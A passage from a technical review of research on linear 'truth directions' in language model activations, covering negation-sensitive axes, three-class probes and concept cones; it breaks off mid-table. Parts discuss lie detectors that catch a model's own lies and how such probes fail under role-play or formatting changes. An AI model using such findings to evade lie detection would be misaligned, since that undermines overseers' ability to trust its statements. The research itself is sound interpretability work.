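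### Memorising first, separating later

The main experiments train every part of the model, including the token vectors and the attention pattern. They use 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 256 dimensions, with $\rho = 0.99$. Within 1,000 batches of 128 examples, the model predicts over 99% of the attributes in true examples. It is equally confident in the memorised attribute when the example is false.

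Linear separation appears abruptly much later, after around 7,500 batches. By then the model has trained on about a million examples, fewer than 10,000 of them false. The probability the model assigns to the memorised attribute in false examples falls at about the same time, which suggests that the model uses the signal as soon as it forms. As in the simplest version, probes find the signal only after normalisation.

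Ravfogel and colleagues report that, by the end of training, a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.91 at the second subject, where the model needs the signal, but only 0.57 at the first attribute. With 32 dimensions, the probe stays at chance at both positions. In four of five runs with three layers, the model instead computed truth at the first attribute and then copied it to the second subject, a route the extra layers allow.

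Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual assertions. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, and made the false ones by replacing an attribute with another of the same kind. The models were small but otherwise more conventional, with two attention heads and a feed-forward network in each layer. The models again memorised first and separated true from false later. For the relation between people and their places of work, true and false sentences became almost perfectly separable in the final layer.

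### Tests in pretrained models

All of these models were trained on data built to satisfy the hypothesis. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary model behaves as the hypothesis predicts, by giving Llama 3 8B CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak. Each came after other sentences that were all true or all false. Across 128 sets of sentences, the probability of the correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

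This fits the hypothesis, but a model that simply continues the pattern in its prompt would also give wrong answers after wrong answers, whether or not falsehoods cluster in its training data.

They then added three times the difference of means to every token's activation at layer 11. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects the model's recall, though a comparison with unrelated directions of the same length would make the result more convincing.

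The other test follows Pythia-6.9B, an open model, using checkpoints saved throughout its training. Each input had four statements, and the first three (the context) were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how much its uncertainty (entropy) rose after a false context, and how well a linear probe could distinguish true contexts from false ones.

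| Training step | Correct completions | Rise in entropy after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.421 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.479 | 0.82 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see signs of the two phases here, since entropy keeps rising after memorisation has slowed. But the phases overlap heavily, and nothing resembles the abrupt jump in the toy model. They suggest that a real model is continually trained on new facts, which would make the phases overlap.

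They found no evidence in Pythia that normalisation creates the separation, which is a bigger problem for the proposed circuit. Instead, the signal builds up gradually over many layers. They present the toy model as one possible mechanism and expect real models to have others.

### Would many relations share one direction?

The toy world has a single relation, and each CounterFact model was trained on only one, so neither experiment can explain why a probe fitted to number comparisons works on Spanish vocabulary. The simplest circuit hints at an explanation, because the direction that separates true from false in it is a position vector, which is unrelated to the subject matter. If a model checked every kind of fact in the same place and in the same way, it could use one direction for all of them. If it looked up different kinds of facts in different layers, the same mechanism could produce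 the task-specific directions that other researchers report.

An experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests that the training data matter too. They trained small transformers on arithmetic from four named sources, using made-up operators that each had a true and a false meaning. In one dataset, two sources were mostly right about every operator and two were mostly wrong. In another, each source was right about different operators. The researchers fitted probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better on the first dataset, where a source that was right about one operator was usually right about the others. However, every equation began with the source's name, so the probes may have detected which source was named rather than whether a statement was true.

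### Does real text have the needed pattern?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence of co-occurrence in natural text, using a corpus of articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened. In 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article, neither event had happened, about twice the 0.044% expected if the events were independent.

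However, these labels don't measure falsehood, because Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who made the *MAVEN-FACT* corpus, told annotators to judge from the text alone. An accurate report that a planned attack never took place would therefore be labelled as containing a non-event, and a false report of an attack as containing a real event. The figures show that denials cluster, but how strongly false claims cluster remains open.

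The toy data also make falsehoods random, whereas people often repeat the same ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely matched these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability that it assigns to the possible solutions. With random errors, the correct solution got 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it got 48.8%, so the model had no preference for the truth. (A different kind of single-rule error left the correct solution with 55.6%, so consistency is not the only thing that matters.)

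Krestnikov measured outputs and did not look for truth directions. But the result matters for the toy model, where "true" means only that an attribute is the one most often paired with its subject in training. A misconception that appears more often than the correct answer would therefore be on the true side of the boundary.

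## The view that truth has a general axis and a polarity-sensitive axis

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else, so negation is a simple test of whether a probe tracks truth. Truth probes failed this test in 2023. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain the failures with a second direction in activation space, along which true statements lie on one side of false ones when affirmative and on the other side when negated. After accounting for this second direction, they find a general truth direction that works for both kinds of statement.

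### Probes that fail on negated statements

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. Their probes were small neural networks that took as input the activation vector at a statement's last word. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about several subjects and tested them on a subject left out of training. They also wrote negated versions of the test statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on those.

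The table gives their accuracies. For the columns headed "some negations", the training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations | Companies | Negated companies, no negations in training | Negated companies, some negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
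| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 | 0.742 | 0.431 | 0.596 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 | 0.766 | 0.460 | 0.629 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 | 0.722 | 0.555 | 0.567 |

Roughly half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 0.5. Without negations in the training data, five of the six results are worse than that. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly more general settings. One candidate they list is "true and contains no negation".

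That candidate doesn't fit the results very well. A probe for it would label every negated statement false and score about 0.5. The actual probe's accuracy of 0.373 suggests that its feature tends to reverse under negation. The reversal is only partial, since a complete reversal would have given an accuracy of about 0.18.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search on pairs of a statement and its negation. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect the negation. Burns and colleagues had included a normalisation step to prevent this, but it didn't work on these data.

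### The additive model

Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation vector of a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau s\, t_P.$$

Here $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $s$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $\mu$ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. Along the general truth direction $t_G$, activations shift one way for true statements and the opposite way for false ones, whatever their polarity. Along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, they shift the same way for affirmative statements, but the shifts are reversed for negated ones.

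| Statement | $\tau$ | $s$ | Position relative to $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ |
| Berlin is the capital of France. | −1 | +1 | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Berlin is not the capital of France. | +1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. | −1 | −1 | $-t_G + t_P$ |

Affirmative statements therefore separate along $t_A = t_G + t_P$, and negated ones along $t_N = t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, with lengths $g$ and $p$, then

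$$\cos(t_A, t_N) = \frac{g^2 - p^2}{g^2 + p^2}.$$

This is the formula from the earlier calculation about truth and close association, with $t_P$ in place of the association feature.

### Why the probe inverts

A difference-of-means probe fitted to affirmative statements points along $t_A$. After subtracting $\mu$, its score for a true negated statement is

$$t_A \cdot t_N = g^2 - p^2,$$

and its score for a false one is $p^2 - g^2$. If $p$ exceeds $g$, false negated statements score higher than true ones, and the probe is wrong about them systematically.

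| Lengths $(g, p)$ | Cosine of $t_A$ and $t_N$ | Affirmative, true / false | Negated, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | −0.88 | 17 / −17 | −15 / 15 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 32 / −32 | 0 / 0 |
| (4, 1) | 0.88 | 17 / −17 | 15 / −15 |

A probe along $t_G$ gives the right sign in all three cases, but it may separate true from false statements poorly. Suppose the lengths are (1, 4) and statements scatter around these positions with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction. The affirmative-only probe then has an AUROC of 0.998 on affirmative statements and 0.005 on negated ones, while a probe along $t_G$ has an AUROC of 0.76 on both. If $g$ were zero, the four kinds of statement would form two overlapping pairs, each with one true and one false kind, and no linear probe could separate true from false in this plane.

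The algebra also suggests why Levinstein and Herrmann gained so little from adding negations. If a fraction $q$ of the training statements is negated, and true and false statements are balanced, the difference of means points along

$$(1-q)\,t_A + q\,t_N = t_G + (1-2q)\,t_P.$$

In the runs tested on negated facts, 550 of about 16,600 training statements were negated. A difference of means on that data would have kept 93% of the $t_P$ component. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ would have dropped out completely. The 93% figure is only a rough guide because the probes in these runs were neural networks, which can adapt in more complicated ways.

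Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that transfer across negation depends more on the model than on the probe. Their results vary widely between models, which in the two-axis picture would mean that models differ in the ratio of $g$ to $p$. With a difference-of-means probe and round clusters, an AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements requires only that $g$ be larger than $p$. The ratio can also change within a model, which would explain why Marks and Tegmark saw the two axes of separation rotate from opposite to aligned across layers. Poulis and colleagues go further and describe the second axis as a passing stage.

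### Fitting the directions and counting dimensions

Bürger and colleagues use one dataset of affirmative statements and one of negated statements for each of six topics, including city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols. They choose the layer where the variance between true and false statements is largest relative to the variance within each class, so their results describe the model at the layer where true and false statements are easiest to separate.

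To fit the directions, they subtract each dataset's mean and then use least squares, which finds the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that best reproduce the remaining vectors. With balanced data, the solution is a pair of averages:

$$t_G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \tau_j \tilde{a}_j, \qquad t_P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \tau_j s_j \tilde{a}_j,$$

where $\tilde{a}_j$ is the activation vector of statement $j$ minus its dataset's mean. For $t_G$, this means flipping the sign of every false statement's vector and averaging the results. The same directions come from taking half the sum and half the difference of $t_A$ and $t_N$. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses that recipe up to scale and repeats the polarity result in small models.

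The fit does not require $t_G$ and $t_P$ to be perpendicular. The inversion rule holds at any angle between them, because the cross terms in $(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P)$ cancel and leave $g^2 - p^2$. If they are not perpendicular, only the formula for the cosine changes.

The fit returns two directions however many the data need, so Bürger and colleagues measure the dimensionality separately. They average the centred activations of the true statements in each dataset and do the same for the false ones, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. They then run principal component analysis on the averages. One component dominates when only affirmative statements are used, but two stand out when negated statements are included, together explaining more than 60% of the variance. These two are nearly the same as $t_G$ and $t_P$. Adding statements joined with "and" or "or", and statements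 translated into German, does not produce a third large component.

After the averaging, the variance that the two components leave unexplained consists mostly of true-false differences found in only some datasets, plus noise from the limited number of statements. The measurement therefore shows that two directions are widely shared across these datasets, but it does not rule out smaller truth directions specific to single topics.

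"Universal" in the title refers partly to generality across models. The final version reports the same two-dimensional subspace in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Google, Meta and Mistral AI released these models in 2023 or 2024, and the largest has 13 billion parameters.

### A classifier built on the general direction

The fitting procedure can subtract a dataset's mean, but a lie detector has to judge single sentences without knowing that mean. This is a problem because affirmative and negated statements can sit at different places along $t_G$. Suppose true and false affirmative statements score 3 and 1 along it, while true and false negated statements score −1 and −3. Truth raises the score by 2 in both cases, but no single cut-off separates true statements from false ones, because the false affirmative statements score higher than the true negated ones.

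The method of Bürger and colleagues, Training of Truth and Polarity Direction (TTPD), corrects for this in three steps:

1. It estimates $t_G$ from balanced affirmative and negated statements, fitting $t_P$ alongside it.
2. It fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a statement is negated, which gives a polarity direction.
3. It scores every training statement along $t_G$ and along the polarity direction, and fits a second logistic regression to these two numbers.

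In the example, let the polarity score be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Subtracting twice the polarity score from the score along $t_G$ gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The classifier is still linear, with one direction and one cut-off. It doesn't use $t_P$, but modelling $t_P$ during fitting keeps it out of the estimate of $t_G$.

*Truth is Universal* reports that its classifier was 94% accurate on simple factual statements. A harder test used 52 scenarios by Pacchiardi and colleagues, in which a model is given some context before it replies and may lie. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote the replies, so a classifier trained on short sentences about topics such as cities and elements had to detect the model's own lies in conversation. It was 93.8 ± 1.5% accurate in the final results. In an earlier round of the same comparison, logistic regression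 reached 79 ± 8% and contrast-consistent search 73 ± 12%.

The small error margin understates the full uncertainty in TTPD's 93.8% accuracy. With 52 scenarios, that accuracy amounts to about three mistakes, and chance alone would give a standard error of about three percentage points if each scenario counts once. The lead over logistic regression is still large. Both methods produce linear classifiers, so the lead must come from how they choose the direction. TTPD averages over balanced data, whereas logistic regression can tilt towards any feature that helps it classify the training statements.

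### What the second axis encodes

The product $\tau s$, or "polarity-sensitive truth", indicates whether a statement would be true with any "not" removed. It is +1 for both "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany", and −1 for the same two statements with France in place of Germany.

Schouten and Bloem arrive at this description from a different method. They take Marks and Tegmark's city statements in Llama-2-7B and write four versions for each city, affirming or denying that it lies in the right or the wrong country. Four versions make six pairs. For each pair they subtract one activation vector from the other, and stack all the differences in a matrix $D$. They then look for directions along which the differences vary more than the original activations $X$ do, by solving

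$$(D^\top D - X^\top X)\,v = \lambda v$$

for the vectors $v$ with the largest $\lambda$. This is an eigenproblem, and it needs no labels for truth.

On held-out cities, the first direction separates true statements from false ones, the second separates statements by the truth of the un-negated proposition, and the third separates them by polarity. The second direction therefore sorts statements exactly as $t_P$ does, which supports the two-axis account in a language model that Bürger and colleagues did not list. The third has no counterpart in their additive model because each dataset has a single polarity, so subtracting the dataset's mean removes polarity, which TTPD has to add back for single sentences.

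The three directions Schouten and Bloem describe are orthogonal because of the method. The matrix in their eigenproblem is symmetric, and the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix can always be chosen to be orthogonal. The design also partly explains why there are three. Once a city's average is removed, the means of the four versions can differ in at most three independent ways, and sentence truth, un-negated truth and polarity are one way to describe them. The informative findings are that the top directions match these three labels instead of mixing them, and that sentence truth comes first.

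The second axis may arise because the model first retrieves whether Berlin is the capital of Germany and then applies the "not", with the result of the first step remaining in the residual stream as $t_P$. But in these data, the un-negated proposition is true exactly when the city and the country belong together, so the second axis could equally be Marks and Tegmark's close association feature. Whether it counts as a truth direction is partly a matter of labelling.

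Number comparisons are harder for the polarity account to explain. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements contain no "not", so $s$ is +1 for both, and the additive model predicts that true and false statements separate in the same direction for each. In LLaMA-2-13B, they separate in opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark's more general explanation covers both negation and number comparisons, but the additive model makes a more precise prediction about negation.

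Marks and Tegmark's interventions also offer some evidence about which axis the model uses when it judges statements. Their difference-of-means vector for affirmative city statements contains both $t_G$ and $t_P$, while their vector for city statements and their negations together contains only $t_G$. In both the 13B and the 70B model, the second vector did more to make the model treat false Spanish translations as true. The test statements were all affirmative, so the $t_P$ component should have helped if the model used it, but it appears to have weakened the intervention.

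### Could the general direction be a mixture?

Averaging over affirmative and negated statements removes $t_P$, but it can't remove a feature that never varies in the training data. A reader of Bürger's summary of the work therefore suggested that $t_G$ might be a combination of narrower features, such as truth combined with whether the text is in French, or truth combined with being at the end of a sentence. A probe along $t_G$ might then fail if the language or format changed.

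The algebra is the same as for negation. Let $l$ be +1 for English and −1 for French, and suppose the model has a language-independent truth direction $t_0$ and a language-sensitive one $t_L$. The truth-related part of an activation vector is then $\tau t_0 + \tau l\, t_L$. In English-only data, $l$ is always +1, so the fitted "general" direction is $t_0 + t_L$. French statements separate along $t_0 - t_L$, so the probe inverts on them if $t_L$ is longer than $t_0$. Ten such yes-or-no factors give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible truth directions, one for each subset of the factors. Researchers can rule out a large direction only if they vary the factors it depends on.

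Bürger accepted that he could not exclude this, since nobody can test every possible change of distribution. He argued that $t_G$ comes from a narrow training set of simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and still works on new topics, new types of statement, other closing tokens such as an exclamation mark, and realistic scenarios, the last of which he considered a particularly significant change. He agreed that it would take many more tests to be confident that $t_G$ is an elementary feature, "if something like that even exists".

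The German statements did not require a third large component, which partly answers the objection about language. Later work has found that other changes do impair generalization. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer conversations in which the lie comes earlier. This is close to the reader's example about the end of a sentence, though the last token of a long conversation may also carry less information about an old statement.

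Bürger also worked on the stress tests of von Klinski and colleagues. The probe there that ranked wrong answers above right ones when truth conflicted with a formatting instruction had been trained on both affirmative and negated statements, so balancing polarity did not prevent this failure. The probe also did poorly on false answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Its AUROC was 0.607 when these answers and the correct ones followed the same character prompt. It was 0.621 in another test, where the prompt described a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.

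The format was part of the problem. Von Klinski and colleagues put the same training statements into a chat template as the model's own assertions and read the activation vector at the end of its turn. The AUROC rose to 0.885 for the role-played answers and 0.791 for the private beliefs, but was still only 0.105 on the formatting test. The direction these probes find therefore seems to include compliance with instructions as a second feature. The probes used logistic regression, so the results don't directly show that TTPD or $t_G$ would fail in the same way.

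Widespread belief is harder to separate from truth than compliance is. Training on both polarities eliminates "true and contains no negation" from Levinstein and Herrmann's list, but not "true and commonly believed". People accept that Berlin is not the capital of France as readily as they accept that it is the capital of Germany, so common belief changes sign under negation, as truth does. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that, for any property $P$, the probability that a sentence is true and has $P$ and the probability that it is false or lacks $P$ add up to one, so a contrast-consistent search probe can satisfy the consistency requirement perfectly while tracking "true and has $P$" instead of truth.

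## The view that true, false and neither are separate signals

The probes described so far place every statement on a scale from false to true, even if the model has learned nothing about the statement's subject. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue instead that models also encode a third signal, for statements that are neither true nor false given what the model has learned, and that the direction for falsehood is not simply the reverse of the direction for truth. The latest version, in the EMNLP 2026 proceedings, tests these claims on sixteen open-weight models from 2024 with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

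### A definition with three values

Let $K$ be the information a model has retained from training, and let $P(\phi \mid K)$ be the support it gives to a statement $\phi$. With two thresholds $\zeta$ and $\xi$, the statement is

- true for the model if $P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$,
- false if its negation has enough support, $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi$,
- neither if both fall short.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object that a single axis assumes $P(\phi \mid K) = 1 - P(\neg\phi \mid K)$, which turns a lack of support for a statement into support for its negation. But this equation holds for ordinary probabilities, which still allow a "neither" class. If the thresholds for true and false are both 0.8, a statement with a probability of 0.5 is neither, and it falls in the middle of a single scale. The definition alone therefore doesn't require a second direction, so evidence for one has to come from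 the activations.

The third class, neither true nor false, required statements the model could not have learned anything about, so the researchers invented names. They split real names into short runs of letters, counted how often each run follows another, and sampled new names from those frequencies, which gave statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They dropped any name that matched or closely resembled a real place in a geographical database or on Google, leaving 219 of 500 city names. They invented drugs, diseases and nouns in a similar way. The three datasets contain 7,252 statements about city locations, 6,903 about which conditions drugs treat and 8,500 about word meanings. About half of the statements in each class are negated.

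### How the probe works

The probe, called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), does not assume that the last token carries the truth signal. It treats each statement as a bag of activation vectors, one per token. Training an is-true classifier takes three stages:

1. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, learns from whole bags. Every token in a false or "neither" statement should score below −1. For a true statement, only the average over its tokens matters. If a bag has eight tokens and only one is informative, the target for the average is $(1 - 7)/8 = -0.75$.
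2. The fitted machine scores all the tokens in the true statements. A token counts as positive if its score is in the top fraction, which the researchers set, and if it belongs to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." All other tokens count as negative.
3. An ordinary support vector machine learns to separate the positive tokens from the negative ones, ignoring which statement each came from.

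The same procedure gives an is-false and an is-neither classifier. A further regression turns their three scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The last step, conformal prediction, decides when the probe should abstain. It gives each possible label an oddness score,

$$\frac{1 - (p_y - \max_{i \ne y} p_i)}{2},$$

where $p_y$ is the label's probability. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the scores are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. The method compares these with the scores of the correct labels in a separate calibration set, and rejects a label whose score would be among the oddest tenth. The probe gives an answer only if exactly one label survives. On average, the surviving labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time.

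### Accuracy and transfer

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure accuracy by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The table gives averages over the sixteen models, without abstention.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on drugs | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Drugs | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

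Probes trained on statements about drugs do slightly better on statements about cities than on those about drugs. This may be because small models haven't learned many of the drug facts. The labels come from a drug database, so a true statement about an obscure drug is labeled true even if nothing the model learned supports it.

When the probe can abstain and only the statements it answers are counted, the correlation within each dataset is 0.98 to 1.00 for cities, 0.83 to 0.88 for drugs and 0.83 to 0.93 for words. Difference-of-means probes, corrected for scatter as in linear discriminant analysis, reach only 0.60 to 0.80 for cities, 0.48 to 0.60 for drugs and about 0.4 for words. But these probes are trained only on true and false statements, and can identify a "neither" statement only by assigning it neither of those labels. The conformal step also labels some ordinary true and false statements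 as neither, which counts as an error. This error affects at most about a tenth of the city statements but is more common for drugs and words. On Gemma-7B-it, 36% of the true drug statements are affected.

A fairer comparison is with a support vector machine that learns all three classes from the last token. Trained on cities, drugs and words in turn, and tested each time on the other two datasets, it averages 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81 for sAwMIL without abstention. Most of sAwMIL's advantage over the two-class probes therefore comes from having examples of the third class. Selecting tokens matters more when the token position is not given in advance. If each probe takes its highest score over the whole statement, the last-token support vector machine drops to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL is as accurate as before.

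### Whether falsehood is the opposite of truth

The is-true and is-false directions have average cosine similarities above −1 for both three-class probes, and sAwMIL's are less negative. One might expect a value of −1 if falsehood were the mirror image of truth. The two directions form a matrix of rank 2, with an effective rank of 1.73 for the last-token machine and 1.93 for sAwMIL. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that truth and falsehood span a subspace of more than one dimension.

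The conclusion that true, false and neither are separate signals does not follow from the cosines. Two class averages always lie on a line, so true and false can only fail to be opposites relative to something else, here the "neither" class. An is-true probe separates true statements from a mixture of false and "neither" statements, so its direction depends on where the "neither" statements are.

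Suppose the three classes are equally large, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at $(0, h)$. Difference-of-means probes then give

$$\delta_{\text{true}} = \left(\tfrac{3}{2}, -\tfrac{h}{2}\right), \qquad \delta_{\text{false}} = \left(-\tfrac{3}{2}, -\tfrac{h}{2}\right), \qquad \cos = \frac{h^2 - 9}{h^2 + 9}.$$

| "Neither" statements at | Cosine of is-true and is-false |
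|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 |
| (0, √3) | −0.5 |
| (0, 3) | 0 |

The three cases differ only in the position of the third class. In each case, the first coordinate separates true from false perfectly, and falsehood is the exact mirror image of truth along that coordinate.

The ranks are no more informative. Any two fitted vectors have rank 2 unless one is an exact multiple of the other, which is practically impossible with noisy data. Effective rank is usually defined as the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's singular values, after scaling them to add up to one. By that definition, two vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.5 have an effective rank of 1.93. The arrangement with "neither" at (0, √3), where all three classes are equally far apart, therefore reproduces sAwMIL's figure even though it has only one truth axis. The figure of 1.73 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.82.

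Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad find it significant that the better probe, sAwMIL, has less opposed is-true and is-false directions. However, sAwMIL's negative examples include early tokens such as "The city of", which the last-token machine is not trained on. Both of sAwMIL's classifiers therefore have to separate the ends of statements from their beginnings. This gives their directions a shared component, which could raise the cosine between them regardless of how truth and falsehood are related.

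### What the third class does show

The performance of the two-class probes is better evidence for a third signal. In the example, "neither" statements score zero on the truth axis wherever $h$ puts them, so a probe could recognise them by their intermediate scores. This often fails in real models. The difference-of-means probe on Gemma-7B labels 79% of the statements about invented cities as false and only 16% as neither. On Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model, it labels 79% as true. Both probes classify around 90% of the real city statements correctly.

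A statement's position along that axis therefore doesn't show whether the model has any information about it. Probes with three classes can identify the invented statements, even on topics the probes were not trained on, so the activations must contain this information in some other direction. A lie detector that uses a two-class probe may give a confident score to a statement about something absent from the model's training data.

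It is less clear what this other direction encodes, because every "neither" statement contains two invented names and the true and false statements contain none. A probe could succeed by detecting unfamiliar names, even if the model had no signal for a lack of support. Transfer between datasets can't rule this out because all three have the same flaw. A better test would use real names whose relation the model has had no chance to learn. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation and suggest using facts from after a model's training.

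They also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They added a direction to the activation vector just before the ending of a statement, subtracted it in a second run, and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's is-true direction, 0.41 for a direction they call TTPD, 0.33 for the last-token machine's direction and 0.16 for the difference of means. TTPD is named after the method of Bürger and colleagues, but the paper's pseudocode differs from that method because it predicts labels from activations and leaves out $t_P$, which the original fits alongside $t_G$.

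The TTPD direction comes from true and false statements only, yet its effect is statistically indistinguishable from sAwMIL's. Finding a direction that influences the model therefore doesn't require the "neither" class. The experiment used no is-false or is-neither directions, so it provides no evidence that the model uses a separate signal for falsehood. To look for such a signal, researchers could remove the direction between the average activations for true and false statements, then check whether a linear probe fitted to what remains can still tell the two apart on new topics.

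### Relabelling the third class

In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same probe and sixteen models to study how much the boundary depends on the third class. They added statements about fictional places and things, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and random vectors that match the average and spread of real activations. Their baseline probe separated true statements from all the others. They then relabelled one of the other groups as true, retrained the probe on the same activations and counted how many genuinely true test statements the retrained probe classified differently.

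The first number in each cell is the average distance between that group's activations and those of true statements. The second is the share of true statements that changed sides.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 0.58 / 4.8% | 0.44 / 12.2% | 0.33 / 40.6% |
| Fiction | 2.28 / 1.1% | 1.30 / 1.3% | 1.41 / 8.2% |
| Random vectors | 1.37 / 2.8% | 1.30 / 4.2% | 1.09 / 7.3% |

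(For fiction in the word dataset, the underlying counts come to 9.0% rather than 8.2%.)

With invented names, the new direction for the word dataset was often nearly perpendicular to the old one. Most of the true word statements whose classification changed went from true to not true, even though the true class had grown. Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. In their account, fiction such as Bikini Bottom appeared in the training data, so models represent it stably and separately, whereas unfamiliar claims that sound factual disrupt the representation of truth.

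The random vectors count against this explanation. They are at least as unfamiliar as the invented names, yet they move the boundary much less. Distance fits the results better, since the closest group causes the most changes in every dataset. A support vector machine depends mainly on the points nearest its boundary, so relabelling a distant group can rotate the boundary only slightly. In the example with three points, relabelling "neither" as true rotates the machine's direction by $2\arctan(1/h)$ when $h$ is at least 1. This is 90° for $h = 1$, 60° for $h = \sqrt{3}$ and 23° for $h = 5$.

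Relabelling "neither" as true in that example also makes the probe separate false statements from everything else. This is the is-false task with its sign reversed, so the rotation measures the same angle as the cosine between the is-true and is-false directions. The rotation has the same weakness as evidence, because it can be large even when true and false lie on a single axis.

We can learn something about truth itself from the differences between datasets. The average distance between true and false statements is 0.40 for cities, 0.29 for drugs and 0.14 for words, and a larger share of labels changes when that distance is smaller. Even before relabelling, the probe correctly classified about 94% of the true city statements but only 70% of the true word statements.

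## The view that truth needs a cone or a nonlinear boundary

Two claims challenge the idea that a few directions and a flat boundary describe how models represent truth. The first is that a model may have many perpendicular directions that each change whether it accepts a statement. The second is that true and false statements may be arranged so that only a curved boundary separates them well. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, because the directions that control a model's answers need not be those along which true and false statements differ.

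### Concept cones

Concept cones come from research on why models refuse requests. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, where earlier researchers had found only a single direction. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to simple true and false statements in *From Directions to Cones*.

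A cone is built from $k$ perpendicular vectors of length one, $v_1, \dots, v_k$. It contains every combination of them with non-negative weights, except zero:

$$\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i v_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\right\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

One vector gives a ray, and two give a quarter of a plane. The weights can't be negative because every direction in the cone should push the model the same way, and reversing a vector reverses its push.

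Yu and colleagues asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and blocked all other outputs. They then searched for the vectors by gradient descent on a weighted sum of three losses:

- The addition loss is low if adding the vector makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements.
- The ablation loss is low if ablating the vector makes the model answer "No" to true statements. Ablation replaces each activation vector $x$ with $x - vv^\top x$, which leaves nothing along $v$.
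- The retention loss is low if the model's replies to unrelated instructions stay the same. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, over the first 30 tokens of each reply.

Single directions worked best about 60% to 75% of the way through the network, at the final token, so the researchers built their cones there. A cone should work throughout its interior as well as along its edges, so they drew 64 random sets of non-negative weights for each cone and intervened with each resulting direction. The table gives the average answer switching rate, the percentage of correctly answered prompts that the model gets wrong after the intervention. All five models are instruction-tuned and date from 2024.

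| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
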